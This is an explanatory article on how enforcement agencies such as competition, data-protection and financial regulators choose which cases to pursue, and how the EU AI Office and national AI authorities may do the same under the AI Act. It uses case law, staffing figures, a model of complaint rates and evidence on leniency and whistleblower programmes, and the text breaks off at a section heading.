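# How enforcement agencies choose which cases to pursue, and how AI authorities should choose theirs

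## Why agencies cannot pursue every case

An enforcement agency is a public body that investigates suspected breaches of a law and can act on its findings, usually with orders, fines or court proceedings. Examples include competition authorities, data-protection authorities and financial regulators. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been an enforcement agency for companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents.

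All of these bodies hear of more possible breaches than their staff can investigate. Customers and rival firms complain, companies report themselves, journalists publish stories, and occasionally an agency's own analysts notice something odd and open an own-initiative case. Case prioritisation means deciding which of these matters to pursue, which to continue and which to drop. It begins with triage, a quick first sorting by urgency and importance, and lasts until the case is closed.

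### What one case costs

An investigation costs an agency salaries, expert fees and, if the firm appeals, years of legal fees. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* (2026), a background note for a meeting of competition officials, measures the burden of a case by the other cases the agency then cannot take, which is a better measure than spending.

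Suppose an agency has 40 investigators, a case against a large platform occupies ten of them for three years, and a small cartel case occupies three for one year. The platform case takes 30 person-years, as much staff time as ten small cartel cases. It may still be the right choice if it ends a practice that harms millions of people. To decide, the agency has to ask whether the platform case is worth more than the ten others, because almost any well-founded complaint is worth investigating when considered on its own.

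Some selection rules (the principles by which an agency ranks its leads) let an agency choose cases without comparing them. An agency that works through complaints in order of arrival is still choosing, because the early complaints use up the staff that later ones would have needed.

In practice, an agency cannot choose cases by arithmetic alone. Some of its staff are committed before any ranking starts, because in many countries a competition authority must review every merger that companies file. Investigators who specialise in cartels may not be free to move to another team. Costs also change during a case, so the OECD describes prioritisation as a continuing process in which an agency keeps reassessing whether a case still justifies the staff assigned to it, though for practical reasons agencies make most of these decisions at set points. Ranking also helps little if an agency hears only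 of weak cases or cannot finish the ones it chooses.

### Case prioritisation and high-level priorities

Many agencies also publish high-level priorities, the sectors or kinds of conduct they will concentrate on for a period. New Zealand's Commerce Commission does this every year. Its 2025/26 list included the grocery and telecommunications sectors, online sales conduct and motor vehicle finance. The Commission also has a list of matters it always treats as priorities, such as cartels and product safety. Brazil's competition authority sets its goals for four years at a time.

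A list like this makes an authority more likely to pursue some cases, but it doesn't decide any individual case. The Commission in Wellington can still drop a weak complaint about a supermarket or pursue a serious one about a business that is not on the list. Of the 30 competition authorities that answered the OECD's survey, 25 said their high-level priorities were at least somewhat likely to influence a decision on a case, but only seven of those said very likely. The authorities were describing themselves and have some reason to present their strategies as mattering, so the true influence may be weaker.

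Priorities also affect which cases an agency takes indirectly, through staffing. If an agency announces a drive against cartels and moves staff to it, fewer people are left for other cases, so those cases become harder to take even before any complaints arrive. In turn, a string of cases in one sector can persuade an agency to make that sector a priority.

If an agency never pursues some kind of unlawful conduct, companies may come to treat it as allowed, which creates a de facto safe harbour. An agency's governing law determines whether it may decline to pursue a complaint even when it could show a breach, a power known as negative discretion.

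### Three families of regulator

Competition authorities deal with price-fixing, abuse of market power and mergers. They hear from customers, suppliers and, very often, competitors of the firm in question, who may know the market well but also stand to gain from an investigation. Because cartels are secret, these authorities also rely on confessions. Under a leniency programme, a cartel member that reports the others can avoid or reduce its fine. Competition authorities cover almost the whole economy, and the OECD gives this as a reason why prioritisation matters even more for them than for regulators of a single sector.

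Data-protection authorities have a quite different caseload. European law gives everyone the right to complain about how their personal data is handled, and very many people do. Many complaints involve one person and one company, such as an employer that ignored someone's request for a copy of their file. A few involve practices that affect everyone who uses a major online service. Both kinds arrive through the same form, and the authority may not be able to tell them apart until someone notices that the same complaint keeps coming.

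Financial regulators start from a better position, because they know whom they supervise. Banks, brokers and fund managers need a licence and must send in regular reports. Regulators also get tips from employees and investors, and they can search trading records for suspicious patterns without waiting for a complaint. Having a register of firms also lets them make random checks, which a competition authority cannot do with cartels because there is no register of them. A regulator that inspects fifty licensed brokers chosen at random learns something about all the brokers on the register.

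### The bodies that oversee AI

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, and it divides enforcement the same way.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. They must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. They have these extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from such models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) lists the four kinds of systemic risk in Commission guidance: help with biological attacks,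 loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can demand information and documents from a provider, obtain access to a model to test it, and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

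Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the EU AI Act's rules on systems such as programs that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for AI that the EU's own institutions use.

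Britain and the United States instead have AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Neither can fine a company or order it to change a model, so their hardest choices are about which tests to spend their researchers' time on. They test models largely by agreement with developers, so their options are limited by how much access developers are willing to give.

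The EU's AI Office watches a fairly small set of companies, most of which it can name, much as a financial regulator does. A market surveillance authority is closer to a data-protection authority, because it covers far more systems, many of them unknown to it, and takes complaints from anyone.

### When the AI Act's duties become enforceable

The Act takes effect in stages, and a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed some of them in 2026. The dates below come from Wilson Sonsini, except the December 2026 date for the new ban, which comes from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

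| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models that reach the market from this date on, but the AI Office cannot yet enforce them |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its powers of investigation and sanction; chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes need labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Content generators already on the market before August 2026 must add machine-readable marks; a ban begins on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent |
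| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models from before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties begin for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

For now, this calendar rules out some cases. Until December 2027, a national authority cannot enforce the high-risk duties for a carelessly built recruitment system, even if it receives a well-documented complaint. It can still act if the system breaks a ban or a transparency rule. Likewise, the AI Office cannot act until August 2027 on a general-purpose model released in early 2025, but it may already be able to act on the same company's next model.

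### How many people there are to do the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

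Other counts of the safety team are similar. The Next Web reported 36 in the same week. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The newest figure, about 40, dates from late September and comes from a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The differences are too small to mean much, and they show no clear growth around the time the unit went from advising companies to policing them.

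It is less clear how many of these people count as enforcers. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, whereas the two teams together have 72. The count probably depends on whether it includes engineers who test models. Either number is small for the work involved. If 38 people were spread evenly over the four systemic risks, nine or ten would have to cover each risk for every provider of a top model. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had already warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

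The new powers should at least save some of this staff time. Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can now demand access and fine a provider that refuses.

Member states are further behind. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, provides a fuller count. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve the bodies that certify AI systems. Twelve, including Germany and France, had partly done so, and six had designated none.

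Even the count of nine is open to dispute. It includes Denmark because of a 2025 law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark still had no national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints. The count and the article may refer to different duties, since new transparency rules had begun to apply four days before the article appeared. Other countries may have made progress since the count was published in June. For example, the *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes a German contact point for AI, a role that still depended on a draft law when the count appeared.

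These counts cover only designations and don't show how many inspectors each authority has hired, although the Act requires every authority to have adequate money, staff and technical means. Much of the work will fall to organisations that are already busy. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 30 European countries and found that 67 percent spread the powers over existing regulators. Ireland has given market surveillance to 15 bodies, and Finland's market surveillance bodies include its medicines and energy agencies. A medicines agency will have to divide its staff between complaints about AI systems and complaints about medicines.

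## What the law lets an agency turn away

The law behind each complaint determines whether a medicines agency may set aside a complaint about an AI system to work on one about a drug. Some laws only require an agency to read a complaint and reply. Others require it to investigate, or to order a correction once it finds a breach. Almost none require it to impose a fine. The more the law requires an agency to do about each complaint, the less negative discretion (freedom to turn cases away) it has, and the less staff time it can spend on cases it chooses itself.

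### Competition complaints to the European Commission

EU courts have long ruled on this question in competition cases, and the leading ruling is Automec v Commission (T-24/90), from 1992. Automec was an Italian car dealer whose contract BMW had not renewed. It complained to the Commission that BMW's dealer network broke competition law, and asked it to make BMW resume deliveries. Automec was also suing BMW in Italy. The Commission rejected the complaint because it saw too little "Community interest" in the case, and Automec challenged the rejection.

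The court, now called the General Court, sided with the Commission. It reasoned that competition law gave a complainant no right to a ruling on whether a breach had taken place. The Commission therefore did not have to investigate either, because an investigation could only serve to collect evidence for such a ruling. The court added that civil courts exist to protect the rights of individuals, whereas the Commission acts in the public interest and can therefore give some cases priority over others. Automec still had a remedy, since an Italian court could apply the same competition rules to BMW.

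The ruling still requires the Commission to examine carefully the facts and legal arguments in a complaint, and to give reasons precise enough for a court to check. The court also made an exception for matters that only the Commission can decide, where a complainant may have a right to a decision. This exception is narrow in competition law, because national courts and authorities can apply most of the same rules. It could matter more for AI models, which only the Commission supervises.

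The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set a further limit in Ufex v Commission (C-119/97 P) in 1999. French courier companies had complained that the French post office was supporting its own express-delivery subsidiary, and the Commission rejected the complaint because the practices had ended. The Court held that the Commission may choose its criteria case by case but may not treat a whole class of situations as outside its task. Even when the conduct has stopped, the Commission has to consider how serious it was and whether its effects persist. This comes close to a ban on de facto safe harbours, but the ban is weak because an agency can still look at every complaint of one kind, reject each for a stated reason and leave the conduct just as safe from enforcement.

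The courts otherwise give the Commission wide discretion. The European Union's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a note to the OECD on the Commission's practice, explains that the Commission may drop a complaint late in an investigation, even if it is convinced that the firm broke the law. Judges check only for factual errors, legal errors, manifest misjudgements and misuse of powers. If they annul a rejection, the Commission can reject the complaint again for better reasons.

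Formal complainants have procedural rights, which Kamiński (2021) describes in *Rejection of Complaints*. The Commission has to tell them why it intends to reject a complaint, and they can respond in writing before it decides. They can then challenge the decision in court. But the Commission doesn't have to answer every argument or look for facts the complainant didn't supply. People who send in market information without a formal complaint get a reply but no decision they can challenge.

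Even these limited rights take up officials' time. The Commission aims to tell complainants within four months what it plans to do, and it often takes longer. According to the European Union note, an evaluation of the procedure found that officials spend significant time on complaints they have already decided not to pursue. The Commission is now considering whether to abolish formal complaints altogether. That would free investigators for other work, but it would also remove the main way for outsiders to make the Commission defend in court its decisions not to pursue cases. The Commission might also receive fewer leads. EU legislators wrote the right to complain into a 2003 regulation to encourage people to report serious breaches, because the same reform had ended companies' duty to notify the Commission of their agreements.

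### National competition authorities and the ECN+ Directive

National competition authorities apply the same EU rules, but until recently many of them had much less freedom to choose cases. The OECD cites a 2017 Commission assessment which found that fifteen lacked full power to set priorities, because they could not reject a low-priority complaint without first investigating its substance. It also found that eight had to investigate cases that were not a priority.

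The ECN+ Directive, named after the European Competition Network, was meant to change this. Under Article 4(5), any authority that has to consider formal complaints must also have the power to reject a complaint because it is not an enforcement priority. Member states had until February 2021 to write this into national law.

Until 2021, France's authority could reject a complaint only if the evidence for it was insufficient. That year it gained an express power to choose its cases, which it used in October 2022 in a case about the press retailers' association Culture Presse and the post office. Hungary's authority had to examine all formal complaints until 1 January 2021. Spain's had to investigate every complaint for evidence of a breach until 29 April 2021. By 2024, only one member state's authority still lacked an explicit power to reject formal complaints on priority grounds.

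The main argument for the change was that an agency with a duty to answer everyone has no time for anything else. Using reports from national experts, Petit (2009) wrote in *Cross-Country Survey of the Discretion of Competition Authorities* that the French authority received 56 complaints in 2007 and opened three cases on its own initiative. The legal duty was probably not the only reason it opened so few, since Petit also blamed the work that leniency programmes create.

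Petit also sets out a serious argument against letting agencies choose their cases freely. Competition law protects all firms and consumers, so the victim of a cartel in a small market has as good a claim to protection as anyone else. The OECD also cites research suggesting that agency staff may prefer prominent or safe cases because these help their careers. Both points support a duty to give reasons, but not a duty to investigate every complaint, which would use up staff time on weak cases and keep the small-market victim waiting too.

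### Data protection: a duty to handle every complaint

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter. Article 57 requires each data-protection authority to handle complaints, investigate them "to the extent appropriate", and inform the complainant of the progress and outcome within a reasonable period. The quoted wording lets an authority decide how deeply to investigate, but not skip a complaint because others matter more. If the authority fails to handle a complaint, or leaves the complainant without news for three months, the complainant can go to court under Article 78.

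The Court of Justice explained the duty in SCHUFA (C-26/22) in December 2023. Two people in Germany had gone through insolvency proceedings that released them from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register deleted this information after six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA kept it for three years. The two complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, which rejected their complaints. In court, the authority argued that a complaint was like a petition, so judges could check only whether the authority had dealt with the matter and told the complainants the result.

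The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the complaints procedure exists to protect people's rights, so authorities must handle complaints with all due diligence and courts must be able to review their decisions in full. A judge may therefore re-examine the facts and the law, which goes well beyond checking for manifest errors, as judges do in competition cases.

Complainants cannot insist on a penalty. In Land Hessen (C-768/21), decided in September 2024, a savings bank employee had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on, and reported the breach to the data protection authority. The customer complained and wanted the authority to fine the bank. The Court of Justice held that an authority that finds a breach must respond appropriately, but need not use its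 corrective powers if they are not necessary to put things right and enforce the law. In exceptional cases, they may be unnecessary because the company has already ended the breach and made sure that it will not happen again.

Handling a complaint and fining a company serve different purposes. A complaint lets a person protect their own right, which is worth little if the authority can ignore the complaint. A fine serves the general interest by punishing the company and deterring others. Once the breach is over and unlikely to recur, a fine does little more to protect the person who complained, so the authority can choose whether to impose one.

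An authority may refuse to deal with requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Austrian authority tried to use this exception against a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about twenty months. In Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde (C-416/23), decided in January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the number of complaints is not enough and that the authority must show that the person intends to abuse the procedure. The Court responded to the concern about workload by saying that member states must give their authorities enough resources to deal with all complaints. The ruling settles the legal question but doesn't give authorities more staff, and an authority that cannot refuse cases will in practice ration its time by delaying cases and investigating them superficially.

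A 2025 law, Regulation 2025/2518, addresses the delay for complaints that involve authorities in several countries. It applies from April 2027. It standardises what a complaint must contain, lets complainants comment before an authority rejects their complaint, and normally limits investigations to fifteen months, with extensions for complex ones. It also lets authorities settle some complaints early if the company has ended the problem and the complainant does not object. Authorities will still have no general power to refuse complaints because they are low priority.

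### Financial regulation and the American rule

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has far more freedom. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it "may" appoint investigators if it has good reason to do so, or if circumstances suggest certain kinds of breach. If a case meets this test, the FCA then asks whether an investigation would serve its statutory objectives, such as protecting consumers, and whether another tool would work better.

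A customer who reports a bank to the FCA has no right to an investigation and may never learn the outcome, because the Act restricts what the FCA can disclose. The customer's own dispute goes to the separate Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to pay compensation. As in Automec, the public enforcer can choose its cases more freely because someone else deals with the individual's claim. Data-protection authorities do both jobs, which helps explain their heavier duties.

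The American rule is even more permissive. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, arguing that the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

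The Court gave several reasons. An agency has to weigh its resources, chances of success and other priorities, and it understands these better than judges do. When it does nothing, it does not use its power over anyone's liberty or property, so a court has less to protect. A refusal also resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges, which American courts have traditionally declined to review. The presumption against review does not hold if Congress has written rules on when the agency must act. The Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought judges should review refusals to act, with deference to the agency.

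### What complainants get under the AI Act

Duties under the AI Act depend on who supervises the product and who complains. The table below draws on the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also uses two European Commission guides for complainants, *AI Act complaints tool* and *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A downstream provider is a company that builds its product on another company's model.

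| Complaint | What the complainant gets | What the authority must do | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, to a national authority, about an AI system | Handling under that authority's own procedure | Evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to think it presents a risk, and order correction of any breach it finds | Complaints that do not supply sufficient reason |
| Anyone, to the AI Office, about an AI system it supervises | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit | Adopt a decision if it finds a breach | Opening an investigation; imposing a fine |
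| A downstream provider, about a general-purpose model | The same, plus a hearing before the Commission closes any proceedings that began with its complaint | Examine the complaint; close by decision any proceedings that end without a fine | Requests for information, evaluations, proceedings and fines |
| Anyone else, about a general-purpose model | No right to complain under the Act | Nothing | The whole matter |

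The European Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement. Yet Article 85 of the AI Act, which gives people the right to complain about AI systems, gives them fewer guarantees than the GDPR does. The authority must take a complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the article does not mention investigating it or telling the person the outcome, although national law may add such rights. According to Recital 170, part of the Act's official explanation, people harmed by AI systems already have effective remedies under other laws. For instance, a rejected job applicant may be able to sue for discrimination.

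Article 11 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance, requires national authorities to carry out checks on an adequate scale and to select them by risk. They have to consider likely hazards, a company's record and consumer complaints, among other things. They also need a procedure for following up complaints. Authorities therefore take complaints into account when choosing what to check, but a complaint may lead to a check on a different product or to no check at all.

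The duty to evaluate in Article 79 is stricter. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system even if other work is more pressing. If it then finds a breach, it must require the company to correct the system or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days. The European Commission has no such duty in competition cases.

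An authority's discretion therefore lies mostly in deciding what counts as sufficient reason. A letter stating that a chatbot seems unsafe probably won't be enough. If the letter includes records of the chatbot recommending dangerous drug doses, the authority will find it much harder to explain why it did nothing.

Article 80 creates a similar duty for systems that a company has wrongly classified as not high-risk, though this will matter mainly once the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough to determine whether the law was broken. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time.

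PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) describes two groups of AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself. One is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and the other is systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office "may" open an investigation into these systems when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

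A national authority that asks the Office to investigate such a system is in a stronger position than a member of the public, because the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. Someone with a good case against a large platform's AI system may therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make the request.

### General-purpose models

The Commission has the widest discretion over general-purpose models. Article 88 makes it their only supervisor, and Article 89 lets it monitor them but doesn't require it to examine a set number. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, but even an alert only allows the Commission to act.

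The powers themselves are optional too, according to *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* in the Commission's online edition of the Act. The Commission may request documents and information. The AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if that information is insufficient. The Commission may then request corrective measures where these are "necessary and appropriate". It can also accept a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the commitments companies offer in competition cases to avoid a formal finding against them.

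The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedural rules, keeps this freedom. The Commission "may" open proceedings that could lead to a fine. If it opens them and finds no grounds for a decision, it must close them by a formal decision, after hearing any downstream provider whose complaint started them. But if it never opens proceedings, the regulation doesn't entitle the complainant to a hearing or a reasoned rejection. A downstream provider that complains about a model therefore has weaker written rights than a company that complains to the Commission about a cartel.

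In Automec, the court let the Commission turn complaints away partly because national courts could apply the same rules, but it made an exception for matters that only the Commission can decide. That exception could become important for complaints about general-purpose models, which no national authority can take over. A downstream provider could argue that it therefore has a right to a decision. The Commission could answer that the AI Act gives it a choice at every step and that the complainant can still sue over its contract. The Commission's answer seems stronger on the wording of the Act, but the EU courts have not yet ruled.

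The Commission can return to a matter it has decided to leave alone. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A request for information, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. The Commission can also reopen closed proceedings, for example if a provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. In urgent cases it can act before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

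### Institutes that need the developer's consent

The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have even more freedom not to test a model, because no law requires them to respond to the public or to test particular models. They have much less freedom to test one, because a developer can refuse access, or give it too late or in too limited a form for a proper test. If an institute has published nothing about a model, outsiders often cannot tell whether it chose not to test the model or could not get access.

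The AI Office no longer needs such consent once it meets the conditions for an evaluation. Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can demand the same access the provider's employees have, and require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The provider must comply by the deadline in the decision.

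## Where leads come from and what each source misses

An agency can choose only among the cases it hears about. Every source of leads reveals some kinds of breach and misses others, so much of the selection happens before the agency opens a file.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists distinguish two ways of finding out about misconduct. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked why the US Congress seemed to do so little to oversee the agencies it had created. In what they called police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decisions, and it steps in when they raise the alarm.

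They argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms. In a patrol, Congress spends time on many decisions that harmed nobody and misses some harmful ones because it examines only a sample. An alarm points to a decision that somebody objects to, and the person who raises it does much of the work. Relying on alarms could therefore look like neglect but be an effective form of oversight that takes Congress little effort.

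According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), congressional committees do spend considerable resources monitoring agencies. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that alarms sometimes work only if individual legislators intervene, which also takes effort. McCubbins and Schwartz themselves accepted that alarms tend to serve individuals and interest groups more than the general public.

For enforcement agencies, the most important limit is that complaints depend on someone noticing a violation and having a reason to report it. Inspections let an agency look for violations itself.

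### How competition cases begin

A study for the European Commission (2024) traced the origin of 215 competition decisions that the Commission adopted between May 2004 and the end of 2022.

| Type of breach | Own initiative | Leniency application | Formal complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels | 21 | 91 | 0 |
| Other agreements between firms | 44 | 0 | 13 |
| Abuse of a dominant position | 28 | 0 | 16 |
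| Agreement and abuse together | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 91 | 30 |

Confessions led to 81 percent of the cartel decisions and to none of the others, because leniency exists only for cartels. The first column overstates how many cases officials discovered on their own, since it includes cases that began with an informal complaint.

Complaints are more prominent in a wider count by the law firm A&O Shearman. According to its *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), 32 percent of enforcement actions in 2025 began with a complaint, 25 percent on the authority's own initiative, 11 percent with a leniency application and 3 percent with a whistleblower. The firm could not establish how the other 29 percent began, and those cases could change the ranking.

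Both counts leave out leads that came to nothing. *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (European Court of Auditors, 2020) reports that only about 15 percent of leniency applications to the European Commission led to a formal investigation. Of those investigations, 60 percent ended in a prohibition and fines, which is about nine successful cases per hundred applications. Some applications went no further because the applicant didn't meet the conditions or had too little evidence, and others because the case was not a priority or suited a national authority better.

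### Complaints from customers and rivals

Customers know what they paid and how a company treated them, but rarely why. Rivals can often explain how a practice works, but they have their own reasons for complaining.

Complainants' selfish motives affect which breaches an agency hears about, even when the complaints are true. A company will complain when a dominant competitor shuts it out of the market, but it has little reason to complain about a cartel it doesn't belong to, because the cartel's high prices let it charge more too.

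Complainants can also tailor their letters to an agency's published priorities. One authority surveyed for the International Competition Network's *Report on ICN Agencies’ Case Prioritisation and Initiation* (2021) said it keeps its detailed priorities private for this reason. Most surveyed authorities with a prioritisation policy published it, mainly to be predictable and to encourage companies to comply. An agency can get most of the benefits of both publication and secrecy by publishing its criteria and asking complainants for evidence on each, since a letter is easier to tailor than invoices or test results.

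Cases that start with a formal complaint also tend to take longer. When the European Commission prohibited a practice after a formal complaint, the median case took 7.2 years, compared with 4.0 years for cases it had opened itself. Part of the gap may come from differences in the types of case, since none of the cartel decisions followed a formal complaint.

### Why equal harms produce unequal numbers of complaints

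A simple model helps to explain what complaint numbers can and cannot reveal:

Expected reports = people harmed × chance of noticing × chance of tracing the harm to its cause × chance of complaining

Suppose two AI systems each harm 10,000 people, costing each person €200. One is a customer-service chatbot that promises refunds the company then refuses to pay. The other is a recruitment program that wrongly lowers some applicants' scores, so they miss out on work. The chances below are invented, and each applies only to the people who got past the previous step.

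| | Refund chatbot | Recruitment program |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of noticing | 90% | 5% |
| Chance of tracing the harm to the system | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of complaining | 5% | 5% |
| Expected complaints | 360 | 2.5 |

The chatbot produces 144 times as many complaints, although the harm is the same and its victims are no more inclined to complain. Most rejected applicants never suspect that anything went wrong, and those who do usually can't tell whether a program or a person was responsible.

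On these figures, each complaint about the chatbot represents about 28 victims, and each complaint about the recruitment program represents 4,000. An agency that ranks problems by number of complaints would rank the chatbot far above the recruitment program. It would do better to also estimate how likely victims of each problem were to complain, even if only roughly.

An agency that expects only a few complaints may also receive none by chance. If complaints arrive independently and the expected number is 2.5, the chance of receiving none is 8 percent. If the recruitment program had harmed 1,000 people instead of 10,000, that chance would be 78 percent.

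Publicity can change the number of complaints without any change in the harm. If a newspaper exposed the recruitment program, and half of the victims then realised what had happened and 80 percent of those traced it to the program, expected complaints would rise from 2.5 to 200. A sudden rise in complaints may therefore mean only that people have learned what to look for.

The model covers only victims, so it leaves out rivals, who may complain even when nobody has been harmed. It also predicts no complaints about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. If an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, an agency that waits for victims to complain will learn of the danger only after an attack. Warnings have to come from people who can see the danger earlier, such as the developer's staff or outside testers.

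### Confessions under leniency programmes

Cartel members know exactly what they agreed and often have the messages to prove it. They also have a strong reason to confess first. One company avoided a reported $1.13 billion fine by revealing a cartel in car starter batteries, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

But confessing makes sense mainly for a company that fears discovery. Members of a stable, profitable cartel that nobody seems to be looking for do better by staying silent. A company may also confess once its cartel is collapsing, which lets it escape a fine while its rivals pay. A leniency programme therefore tends to reveal the cartels whose members trust each other least, and it depends on other forms of detection to make companies fear discovery. The OECD recommends combining leniency with analysis of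 public procurement data and tips from outsiders.

The auditors found that leniency applications to the European Commission had fallen significantly since 2015. They thought there might be fewer cartels, companies might have become better at hiding them, or companies might fear lawsuits from victims, since leniency protects them from fines but not from paying compensation. An agency would need to respond in opposite ways depending on which explanation is right, and it can't tell from the number of applications alone. Worldwide, applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

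Leniency has no close parallel in AI safety. A developer that skips a required safety evaluation usually acts alone, so no other company could confess. The developer's own employees are best placed to report the violation.

### Whistleblowers and rewards

Employees can see internal documents and know who made which decisions, but they risk their jobs and careers by reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays them to take that risk. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. In fiscal year 2025, 48 people received about $60 million in total, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

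In the same fiscal year, informants and other agencies contacted the SEC about possible violations 53,753 times, a record and almost 19 percent more than the year before, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It filed 456 enforcement actions and closed 1,095 matters without one, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). Many of these matters began in earlier years, so the figures can't be used to calculate a success rate for tips, but there are far too many tips for most to lead to a case.

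The SEC's whistleblower programme received about 27,000 tips, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Their tips may distort the SEC's breakdown of what whistleblowers report, in which market manipulation is the largest category at 28 percent. An agency should therefore count informants as well as reports, so that it doesn't mistake many tips from one person for a widespread problem.

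The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five in 2025. That rule discourages people from claiming credit for cases they didn't contribute to, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending thousands of tips. The SEC also reduces rewards for people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. Without the reduction for late reporting, an employee could earn more by letting a fraud grow, since the reward is a share of the sanctions.

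Rewards may explain some of the SEC's success in attracting tips. The European Commission has had an anonymous reporting tool for competition cases since 2017 but doesn't pay for tips. By the 2020 audit, the tool had led to one inspection and no formal proceedings, although it had provided background information on markets.

### Mandatory reports, referrals and an agency's own monitoring

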